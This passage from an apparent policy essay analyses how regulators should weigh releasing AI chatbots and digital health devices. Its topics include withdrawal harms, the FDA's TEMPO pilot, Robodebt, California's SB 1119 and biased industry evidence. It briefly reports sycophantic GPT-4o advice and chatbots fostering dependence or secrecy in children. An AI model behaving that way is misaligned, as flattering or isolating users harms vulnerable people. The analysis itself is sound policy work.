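Suppose teenagers could use the chatbot for two school years, and the earlier figures apply to each year (B = 1, H = 4 and p = 0.7). If the regulator had to decide for both years at once, release would be worth 2 × (0.7 − 1.2) = −1.0, and the threshold would still be 0.8.

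Now suppose that one year of use reveals which kind of chatbot it is, and that the regulator withdraws a harmful one at the end of that year. If the harm stops on withdrawal, there is a 70% chance of two good years and a 30% chance of one bad one. Release is worth

(0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 4) = 0.2

and the threshold falls to H/(2B + H) = 4/6, or about 0.67. If the harm persists, the teenagers who used the chatbot in the first year lose another 4 units in the second, although they have stopped using it. Release is then worth 1.4 − (0.3 × 8) = −1.0, exactly as if the regulator had no power to withdraw the chatbot.

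The regulator could also withhold the chatbot for the first year, have someone study it, and release it for the second year only if it proves beneficial. That is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, ignoring the cost of the study and any harm to the people in it.

| | Harm stops on withdrawal | Harm persists |
|---|---|---|
| Value of releasing now | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Value of studying first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lowest p at which releasing beats never releasing | 0.67 | 0.80 |
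| Lowest p at which releasing beats studying first | 0.80 | 0.89 |

So at p = 0.7, reversibility makes release better than a permanent refusal but still worse than a study. Releasing now and studying first lead to the same second year, so releasing now is better only if the first year is worthwhile by itself, which requires p to reach the original threshold of 0.8. When harm persists, a mistake in the first year does 8 units of harm against a possible gain of 1, and the threshold rises to 8/9.

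This analysis assumes that the regulator learns as quickly from a study as from a release. If a study had only a 25% chance of giving an answer within the year, and the chatbot stayed off the market without one, studying would be worth 0.175, slightly less than releasing. But a release may not give an answer either, because companies often have no comparison group. If the chatbot stays on sale when the results are unclear, releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear answer is at least 83%. If the regulator withdraws it when the results are unclear, a 71% chance is enough.

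Withholding can also do permanent damage. A teenager who drops out of school during the year spent studying the system may not go back. If a good first year brought a lasting benefit worth 1 more unit, releasing now would be worth 0.9 when the harm is reversible, which is more than studying first. People with a fatal illness and no other treatment are often in this position, and some teenagers may be too.

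### Withdrawing the product without undoing the harm

A company can replace an AI model quickly, but the harm the model has already caused may remain. OpenAI began replacing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, much faster than a drug company could recall a drug from pharmacies and homes. Anyone who had quit a job or stopped taking medication on the model's advice still had to deal with the consequences.

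Death is the extreme case of irreversible harm. Lost schooling is harder to notice, since a pupil who gets good marks with a chatbot's help may not know that she is missing anything. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. A student can catch up on a few topics in a weekend, but probably not on two years of maths just before a final exam.

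Dependence is partly reversible. Some teenagers who lose a chatbot they relied on will turn back to their friends within weeks, while others will find that those friendships have ended. In the two-year example, if f is the share of the harm that continues after withdrawal, the expected value of release is 0.2 − 1.2f, which is zero when f is one-sixth. So even if five-sixths of the harm stopped when the chatbot was withdrawn, releasing it would bring no expected net benefit.

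A company that wants an easier standard because its product is reversible should therefore have to supply evidence about f. Being able to switch off a server doesn't show that users recover, but the company could run a trial that ends access on a planned date and then follows the participants for several months.

### When withdrawal hurts

Taking a chatbot away can itself cause harm. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, removed its erotic roleplay feature. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Many adult users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt their companion had become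 someone else, and that this feeling predicted mourning. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, thought the product was dangerous, but she still complained that the company hadn't addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on the chatbots.

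OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because many users protested. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that could be several hundred thousand people. Some of them saw it as a friend or partner. In Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o was one of the older models that reinforced delusions and mania much more often than newer ones, so the people most upset to lose it may have included some it was harming.

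The protests show that withdrawing these products harms users, but not that the products were good for them, since people also suffer when they give up a drug that is damaging them. If W is the harm of withdrawal per user, releasing the chatbot in the two-year example with reversible harm is worth 0.2 − 0.3W, which is negative once W is above about 0.67. A year later, a regulator that knows the chatbot is harmful should withdraw it if W is below 4, the units of further harm it would otherwise do. If W is between about 0.67 and 4, the company should not have released the chatbot, and the regulator should still withdraw it.

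W probably grows the longer people use a companion, which is a reason to set an early date for the decision. Companies can reduce W by giving notice, tapering access, letting users keep their conversations and putting the most dependent users in touch with a person. A regulator could ask for a plan covering these steps before launch, when the company still needs permission and so has more reason to agree.

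### Drugs approved before full proof

American drug regulators have long approved some drugs before the proof of benefit is complete. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who were dying while they waited, the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then usually run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

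Accelerated approval got several HIV drugs to patients years earlier, and later trials confirmed that they worked. But in a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose trials were overdue.

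Part of the reason is that a company already selling its drug has less to gain from a trial that might end the sales. Patients also have less reason to join one, because they might get a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) followed 46 cancer uses that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, including some without that evidence. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. These figures don't prove that the early approvals were mistakes. When patients have few alternatives, a drug that turns out to be useless may have been worth trying. But patients who took a drug for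 one of the ten withdrawn uses bore the side effects without the benefit they had hoped for.

Withdrawal was slow when a company resisted. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it didn't help. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing and argued that the drug might still work in women at the highest risk. The company was supposed to prove that the drug worked, but by default it could keep selling Makena until April 2023, four years after the failed trial.

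In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA must set the conditions for the trial by the time of approval, and the company must report progress about every 180 days. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure that still gives the company a chance to object.

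### How the TEMPO pilot works

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), announced in December of that year, gives some digital health products a similar head start. A company can ask the agency not to enforce requirements that legally apply to its device. In return, the agency expects the company to collect data on patients and eventually apply for ordinary authorisation.

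TEMPO depends on ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare program that began in July 2026. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, along with some younger disabled people, so the patients are vulnerable by most definitions. ACCESS makes recurring payments to care providers for managing chronic conditions, and ties the money to measurable results such as lower blood pressure. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a device must meet several conditions:

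- Its manufacturer is based in the United States.
- Patients use it alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
- It is meant to improve one of the conditions in four groups, which cover early risks such as prediabetes, established heart, kidney or metabolic disease, chronic musculoskeletal pain, and depression or anxiety.
- It doesn't present a potential for serious risk to patients.

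The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each group, or roughly 40 in total. Its notice sets no limit on the number of patients.

The FDA suggests that a company submit data showing its device is adequately safe, along with support for "a reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". The company doesn't need to have proved that the device works. This is a much lower standard of proof than the usual "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

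The FDA may waive requirements such as premarket authorisation and the rules for experimental devices. It may also waive the federal rules on informed consent and ethics board review, which exist largely to protect people from untested products. The waivers can differ between devices. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) gives premarket authorisation and the experimental device rules as examples of requirements the agency won't enforce, but doesn't list every waiver a company received.

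Care providers must still obtain "enhanced consent" from patients before using a TEMPO device, according to *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs ACCESS, offers sample wording in its *Beneficiary Notices*. The sample tells patients that the FDA hasn't evaluated whether the device works for this purpose and may receive data about their use of it. Patients can agree by accepting terms and conditions. The sample doesn't mention the device's risks or alternative treatments, both of which ordinary research consent must cover, although CMS warns that other laws may require further disclosures.

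The sample also says that patients can end their enrolment with a provider only after 90 days. A patient who dislikes an AI therapist after a week apparently can't move to another ACCESS provider for the same condition for almost three months, though the sample doesn't require them to keep using the device. An ethics board would probably have objected to this restriction, since people in medical research can normally leave whenever they like.

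### The first companies

The FDA selected the glucose monitor maker Dexcom for its digital device pilot in July 2026, and three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

| Company | What the device does | Some of the people it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI advice to help screen for diabetes and control blood sugar | None listed |
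| Cadence | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs | People with heart failure or active cancer, pregnant women |
| Limbic | Delivers cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice | People with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or dementia |
| SonderMind | Offers an app to adults with depression or anxiety who are already in therapy or on medication | People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or PTSD |

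Becker's Behavioral Health lists Cadence and Limbic as the companies using generative AI. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, agrees about Limbic but describes Cadence's software as algorithm-driven and attributes generative AI to Dexcom's device. Patients talk to Limbic's AI voice in scheduled 20-minute calls and can also call at any hour, while clinicians review the sessions and receive alerts.

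Limbic's evidence is better than most. The company randomly assigned 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry to one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians who didn't know which kind of therapist was in each transcript rated them for skill in cognitive behavioral therapy. The models inside Limbic's software averaged 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. But as Giese points out, one good session doesn't show that a patient recovers over several weeks. The study also included nobody who had reported being at risk of self-harm.

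It looks less impressive at detecting danger. The component that flags messages about suicide or harm to others has an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. A detector that caught 69% of the dangerous messages and was right in 69% of its alerts would get that score. Clinicians who review the sessions can catch some of what it misses, though perhaps not before the call ends.

Cadence has data on more people but no comparison group. MedTech Dive reports that in an analysis of more than 23,000 people who used Cadence's software, blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg over 30 weeks. That could be a useful improvement, but people often start treatment when their readings are unusually high, and some of those readings would have fallen anyway.

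### Could the FDA stop a TEMPO device?

On paper, TEMPO gives the FDA more freedom to stop a product than accelerated approval does.

| | Accelerated approval since 2022 | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before use | A measured effect reasonably likely to predict benefit | Adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of possible benefit |
| Evidence afterwards | Usually a confirmatory trial | Data from ordinary use, then an application for authorisation |
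| Progress reports | About every 180 days | At an interval the company proposes, such as six months |
| Deadline | The FDA sets conditions by the time of approval | The company proposes a timeline and discusses it with the FDA |
| If the evidence is bad | A withdrawal procedure with a chance to object | No published procedure |

A drug company with accelerated approval has legal permission that the FDA must withdraw if it wants to stop sales. A TEMPO company has only the agency's statement that it won't enforce the law for now. *Staying on TEMPO*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, interprets the pilot as letting the FDA narrow or end this arrangement if safety concerns arise or the company misses its milestones. If a TEMPO product turned out like Makena, its maker would therefore have a much weaker legal basis for resisting the FDA.

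CMS can separately remove care providers that fail its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and it plans to publish their results. Because payment depends on results, a provider whose patients don't improve should also earn less. These measures would discourage providers from using a useless device even if the FDA did nothing. But they could also tempt providers to enrol people who are likely to get better anyway, which would make the device look more effective than it is.

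It is harder to know when to stop. If Limbic reports that half its patients feel much better after three months, the FDA still won't know how many would have improved without it. ACCESS includes a randomised control group, whose members can't enrol with any provider for 12 months. CMS assigns people to this group when a provider checks their eligibility, so it could in principle compare people who sought care from Limbic and got it with those who were turned away. That comparison would still measure Limbic's whole service, including its clinicians. CMS can probably see both groups' hospital admissions in its billing records, but it would need to survey the control group to learn whether their depression had lifted.

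Rare harms are harder still. A dangerous update could reach every patient in a day, so a report every six months is too slow, and the agreement with each company would need to require immediate reports of serious incidents. The FDA suggests that companies report adverse events and new risks, but unlike the stopping rule in a staged release, its notice doesn't set a number of injuries that would end a device's participation.

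Hogan Lovells pointed out in December 2025 that the notice also left out how long a device could stay in the pilot, how a company would leave it, and what would happen if the data were inconclusive or negative. The FDA has since said that it will discuss timelines for applications with each company, but its public answers about the pilot still set no time limit. Inconclusive data may be the most likely result. In the two-year example, a release that was worthwhile when the regulator withdrew products with unclear results could be a mistake if the regulator left them on sale. Millions of people were already using e-cigarettes by the time the FDA began deciding on applications for them.

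That could happen here if ACCESS grows quickly. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported in September that the government was rapidly expanding ACCESS. If 200,000 older people came to rely on an AI therapist, W would be large, and officials would find it hard to switch the therapist off over data that were merely disappointing. Limbic's clinicians can take over from the AI, which gives its patients more protection than Replika's users had. But if each clinician supervises many more patients than they could treat, they couldn't take over for all of them at once.

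The FDA has a reasonable case for starting before the proof is complete with the products chosen so far. Clinicians supervise the treatment, the companies exclude many of the patients most likely to suffer lasting harm, and leaving depression and high blood pressure untreated is also harmful. The agency could make the arrangement much safer by giving each waiver an end date. If the company hadn't applied for authorisation by then, with data from a proper comparison group, the waiver would lapse and the company would have to move its patients to other care under a plan agreed at the start. Companies with unclear results could then no longer keep selling because nobody had made a decision, and those with good results would lose little.

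## Who has to produce the evidence

Setting an end date for a waiver pushes a company to deliver data, but the company still runs the study and picks the comparison group. It may be best able to do this, but it also has the most to gain from a favorable result.

### Five candidates and three tests

If a school has bought the support chatbot for its 14-year-olds, five parties could supply evidence about whether it helps the students. A legislature could choose among them by asking who holds the data, who can produce evidence most cheaply, and who profits if the evidence is favourable.

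| | Data already held | Evidence that is cheap to produce | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations, safety flags and test results for all users | Tests of the model, comparisons between versions | Gains sales if the chatbot looks good |
| Deployer (the school) | Attendance, counselling referrals, what staff did after an alert | Results in its own setting | Wants to justify the purchase |
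| Regulator | Whatever companies submit or the law lets it demand | One standard test applied to every company | Gains no sales, but wants to avoid blame |
| Independent researcher | Usually very little | Careful studies, once somebody provides data and funding | Gains no sales, but may prefer a striking result |
| Affected person (the pupil) | Her own experience and perhaps her messages | An account of what happened to her | May want compensation or continued access |

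The developer does best on the first test and often on the second, but worst on the third. In the incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, harm to children accompanied misuse or failures of deployment and governance more often than it accompanied defects in the model, so a developer that tests only its model will miss much of this harm. The school can see what its staff do when an alert arrives at midnight. The pupil can report how she feels, but she doesn't know how she would have felt without the chatbot.

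Since nobody does well on all three tests, it makes sense to divide the work. A law could make the developer pay for a study and hand over its data, have a researcher the developer didn't choose run the study, and keep the product off the market until the results arrive. The developer would still bear the burden of proof.

### Robodebt

The worst arrangement puts the burden of proof on whoever has the least data, money and time. Australia's government did this between July 2015 and November 2019 with Robodebt, an automated system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but a more sophisticated system could put the burden on the same people.

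The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her $26,000 averages out at $1,000 a fortnight for the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each fortnight on benefits, or $5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

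Averaging income works for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Newstart and Youth Allowance recipients made up 75% of those affected, and The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that only 20% to 40% of people on those benefits had earnings while receiving them. Any wages the others earned that year came from before or after they were on benefits.

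According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, people whose figures didn't match received a letter telling them to disprove the claim or pay. The woman in the example would have had to find old payslips or bank statements, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. If she hadn't replied, the government would have treated the average as fact.

The government had some reason to ask her, since she knew when she had worked and a letter is much cheaper than an investigation. But it could have asked her employer, and had little incentive to, because an unanswered letter brought in money. Asking for payslips would have been reasonable if silence hadn't created a debt.

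In the resulting class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The judgment describes a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the two sides. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

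In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The recommendations in the commission's *Report* (2023) include a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. The commission also recommended that the government stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection.

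Colorado has drafted rules that would put more of the burden on the deployer. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a person refused a home because of an automated system could ask for a human review. A landlord who thought the review commercially unreasonable would have to prove it with specific evidence. Where possible, the landlord would have to delay the refusal until the review was over. But the applicant would have to request the review, and the people who most need one may be the least likely to ask. The law behind these rules is also narrower than the one it replaced. Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, while the new one centres on disclosure (Byte Back, 2026).

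### What California's SB 1119 requires

California will require companies themselves to produce more evidence about companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that releases a new or materially changed chatbot must first document the risks to children. It has to summarise its test results for each kind of harm the act covers, describe its methods, and explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

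This falls well short of a precautionary standard. No agency approves the assessment, the company doesn't have to study any children, and no test result automatically keeps the chatbot off the market. An earlier version, summarised by CalMatters, would also have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors, but the legislature removed that duty.

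The definition of harm also has a gap, because it counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child". A company could read this as permission to ignore distress that mainly affects children with an eating disorder or a history of psychosis. Physical harm has no such limit, so self-injury would still count.

Under the act, a company that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This makes the main evidence less likely to be gone if the family sues.

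Anyone can report an incident to the company and, from 2028, to the state attorney general. But the act doesn't require the company to tell the state about a death, whereas American supplement makers have to report serious injuries to the FDA.

The first outside audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before a chatbot's launch, whichever is later, and another is due every two years after that. A company also needs an audit before releasing a change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor checks whether the company follows the act and how it tested its safeguards, but not whether children are better off.

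Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over missing safeguards, such as a crisis protocol, but not over a careless risk assessment or a skipped audit. Parents who suspect a company avoided looking for a danger will therefore depend on a prosecutor to act.

The April 2026 version of a parallel bill, AB 2023, would have given outsiders much more information than the act Newsom signed. The table compares the two, using the description of the bill in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026).

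| | AB 2023 in April | SB 1119 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years |
| What the attorney general receives | The audit report | A summary, and the report on request "for cause" |
| What researchers can get | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | Nothing beyond what the public sees |
| What the public can see | An annual report by the attorney general, and incidents other people reported to the company | A high-level summary of each audit on the company's website |
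| Punitive damages | Listed | Not listed |

The signed act protects trade secrets better but changes little for researchers. They can read that a company tested its crisis protocol, but they have no right to the data they would need to check how well it works.

### Colorado's test of reasonable measures

California's act repeatedly uses the word "reasonable" without explaining how much a company must do. Colorado's draft rules are more specific about two duties in the state's chatbot law, which requires "technically feasible" measures against sexual content and "reasonable" measures against responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a child from other people.

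For sexual content, the attorney general would ask whether the company could document that it had tested a safeguard, considered alternatives and found that further safeguards weren't feasible. The alternatives include "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot, so a company couldn't excuse a dangerous product by saying nobody knew how to make it safer. For emotional dependence, the attorney general would look for regular tests based on realistic conversations with minors. These would check, for example, whether the chatbot asks a child to keep secrets or uses guilt to stop her from leaving. The company should also confirm that its safeguards still work after an update.

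The attorney general would weigh these factors, so the state would still have to bring a case. But a company without records would do badly on most of them, so companies have a strong reason to produce evidence before anyone asks. Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence other states, because no other state with a companion chatbot law has comparable guidance.

The Colorado Department of Law would also make annual reports more useful. A company would have to report its total number of conversations, how many crisis referrals it made, and what share of those referrals involved a real risk of suicide or self-harm. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 190 users, 90 of them correctly, and missed ten. Its referral accuracy would be 47%, which reveals the false alarms but not the ten people it missed. The rules therefore also ask how the company finds and measures missed cases,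 and let the attorney general demand the underlying records. (The draft needs some proofreading. It makes the first report due on 1 July 2027 but has it cover the whole of 2027.)

### Selective reporting

Drug companies have produced most of the evidence about their own products for decades, and their record shows what to expect if AI developers do the same. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the trials that companies had sent to the FDA with the ones doctors could read in journals. The FDA had considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, and 11 were published in a form that made the results look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, although the FDA had considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

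A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results. Yet the company-funded studies scored about as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding. Even when its trials are well run, a company can get favourable results by choosing a weak comparison, such as a waiting list, or by publishing only the trials that worked.

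Suppose a harmful chatbot has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial and a beneficial one has an 80% chance. One pass is then 32 times as likely from a beneficial chatbot. But if the company runs 20 independent trials and reports only the best, a harmful chatbot has a

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of passing at least once, while a beneficial one is almost certain to. The reported pass is now only 2.5 times as likely from a beneficial chatbot. In the earlier example, where half of all support chatbots were beneficial and the threshold for teenagers was 0.8, the company needed a result four times as likely. A regulator who knew about the other 19 trials would refuse the chatbot, and one who didn't would approve it.

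Running twenty clinical trials and reporting only the best would be expensive, but software companies can get a similar effect cheaply by measuring many outcomes or testing many versions, then reporting only the best result. Drop-out can also make a bad product look effective. *Rigorous and rapid evidence assessment in digital health* notes that when an app is unpleasant to use, only the most motivated patients may stay, and they often improve whatever the treatment does. Counting only the people who finished would attribute their improvement to the app.

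### Registration, auditors and access

Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial. Researchers enter the trial in a public database before it starts and state what they will measure. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005, and in 2007 Congress required companies to post the results of many drug and device trials. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register in advance. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

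Trial registration works less well when nobody enforces it. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) found that only 41% of trials subject to the American reporting rule had posted results on time. For chatbots, *Digital Mental Health for Schizophrenia and Other Severe Mental Illnesses* recommends that researchers register their plans so that more negative findings are published. SB 1119 requires companies to summarise their tests but not to announce them beforehand, so an auditor would have to find any tests missing from the summary.

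Auditors have their own incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants polluted less.

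SB 1119 copies only part of this. One version of its audit section forbids financial ties between the auditor and the company, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Another version, without those rules, applies if a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. Both versions let the company choose its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again in two years still has a reason to be lenient. If the attorney general assigned the auditors, and companies paid for them through a common fund, the audits would cost about the same and deserve more trust.

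Researchers with access to a company's data could study whether lonely teenagers get lonelier when they use its AI, which compliance audits don't measure. The data are extremely private, and a 14-year-old's conversations about suicide could identify her even without her name. Researchers could analyse the data on the company's systems and take away only totals, and a regulator could select the projects so that the company couldn't choose those likely to make it look good.

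### Why research lags behind products

Even a researcher with full access may finish only after the company has replaced the model. Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, argue that this delay benefits companies. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content, while scientists were still debating whether digital technologies cause harm.

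Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to academics, who lack money and data, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works. Good causal evidence then comes late or never, which makes it harder for governments to regulate and gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Matias says some companies have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research needed to produce it.

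Orben and Matias argue that researchers now often have to prove that a technology causes harm before they are allowed to test a remedy. They want public registries where people can report harm, and a system of "minimum viable evidence" that would let testing start on weaker evidence. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the threshold, which would drop further if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests.

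The release threshold formula supports much of this. Suppose researchers want to try a one-hour limit on conversations with a random half of teenage users. If they are right that long conversations do harm, each of those users gains 1 unit of benefit. If they are wrong, each loses 0.1. The trial is worthwhile when the chance that they are right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Such weak evidence wouldn't justify a permanent ban on long conversations, because a mistaken ban does far more harm than a mistaken trial.

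Lowering the threshold for companies that obstruct research is also sensible, and EU courts will be able to do something similar when a company withholds evidence. It is hard to decide what counts as obstruction, since a company that refuses to share children's messages might be hiding something or protecting the children. Registries can alert researchers to a new kind of harm, but they can't show how common it is, just as the collected accounts of chatbot delusions can't.

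### Do these duties favour large companies?

Small companies have a reasonable complaint about the cost of these requirements. The American Innovators Network, which opposed both California bills, argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). If an assessment and audit cost $500,000, a company with 10 million users pays five cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $50 per user.

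Evidence from privacy law suggests that the effect is real but may not last. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson and colleagues studied the suppliers of advertising and other web tools when Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of that increase had disappeared by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising.

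Large companies may also welcome rules they can easily afford. OpenAI helped propose the ballot measure that both California bills built on, and a company that helps write a law can favour duties it already meets. A more charitable explanation comes from the lawyer Kandi Parsons, quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), who says companies generally prefer all their competitors to face the same requirements. Without a common rule, a company that pays for careful testing can lose customers to one that doesn't.

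SB 1119 makes some allowances for small companies. They can assess several similar chatbots together and reuse work done for another law, and those with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. The audit exemption seems too generous, because revenue is a poor guide to how many children a product could hurt. Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot in the Sewell Setzer case, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 but earned far less than $500 million, so it would have qualified.

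The number of young users would be a better basis for an exemption. A company with a few thousand could run a standard set of tests that the state provided for free, and would need an outside audit only once it had grown. A very small company could still release something dangerous, so it should have to report serious incidents from its first day.
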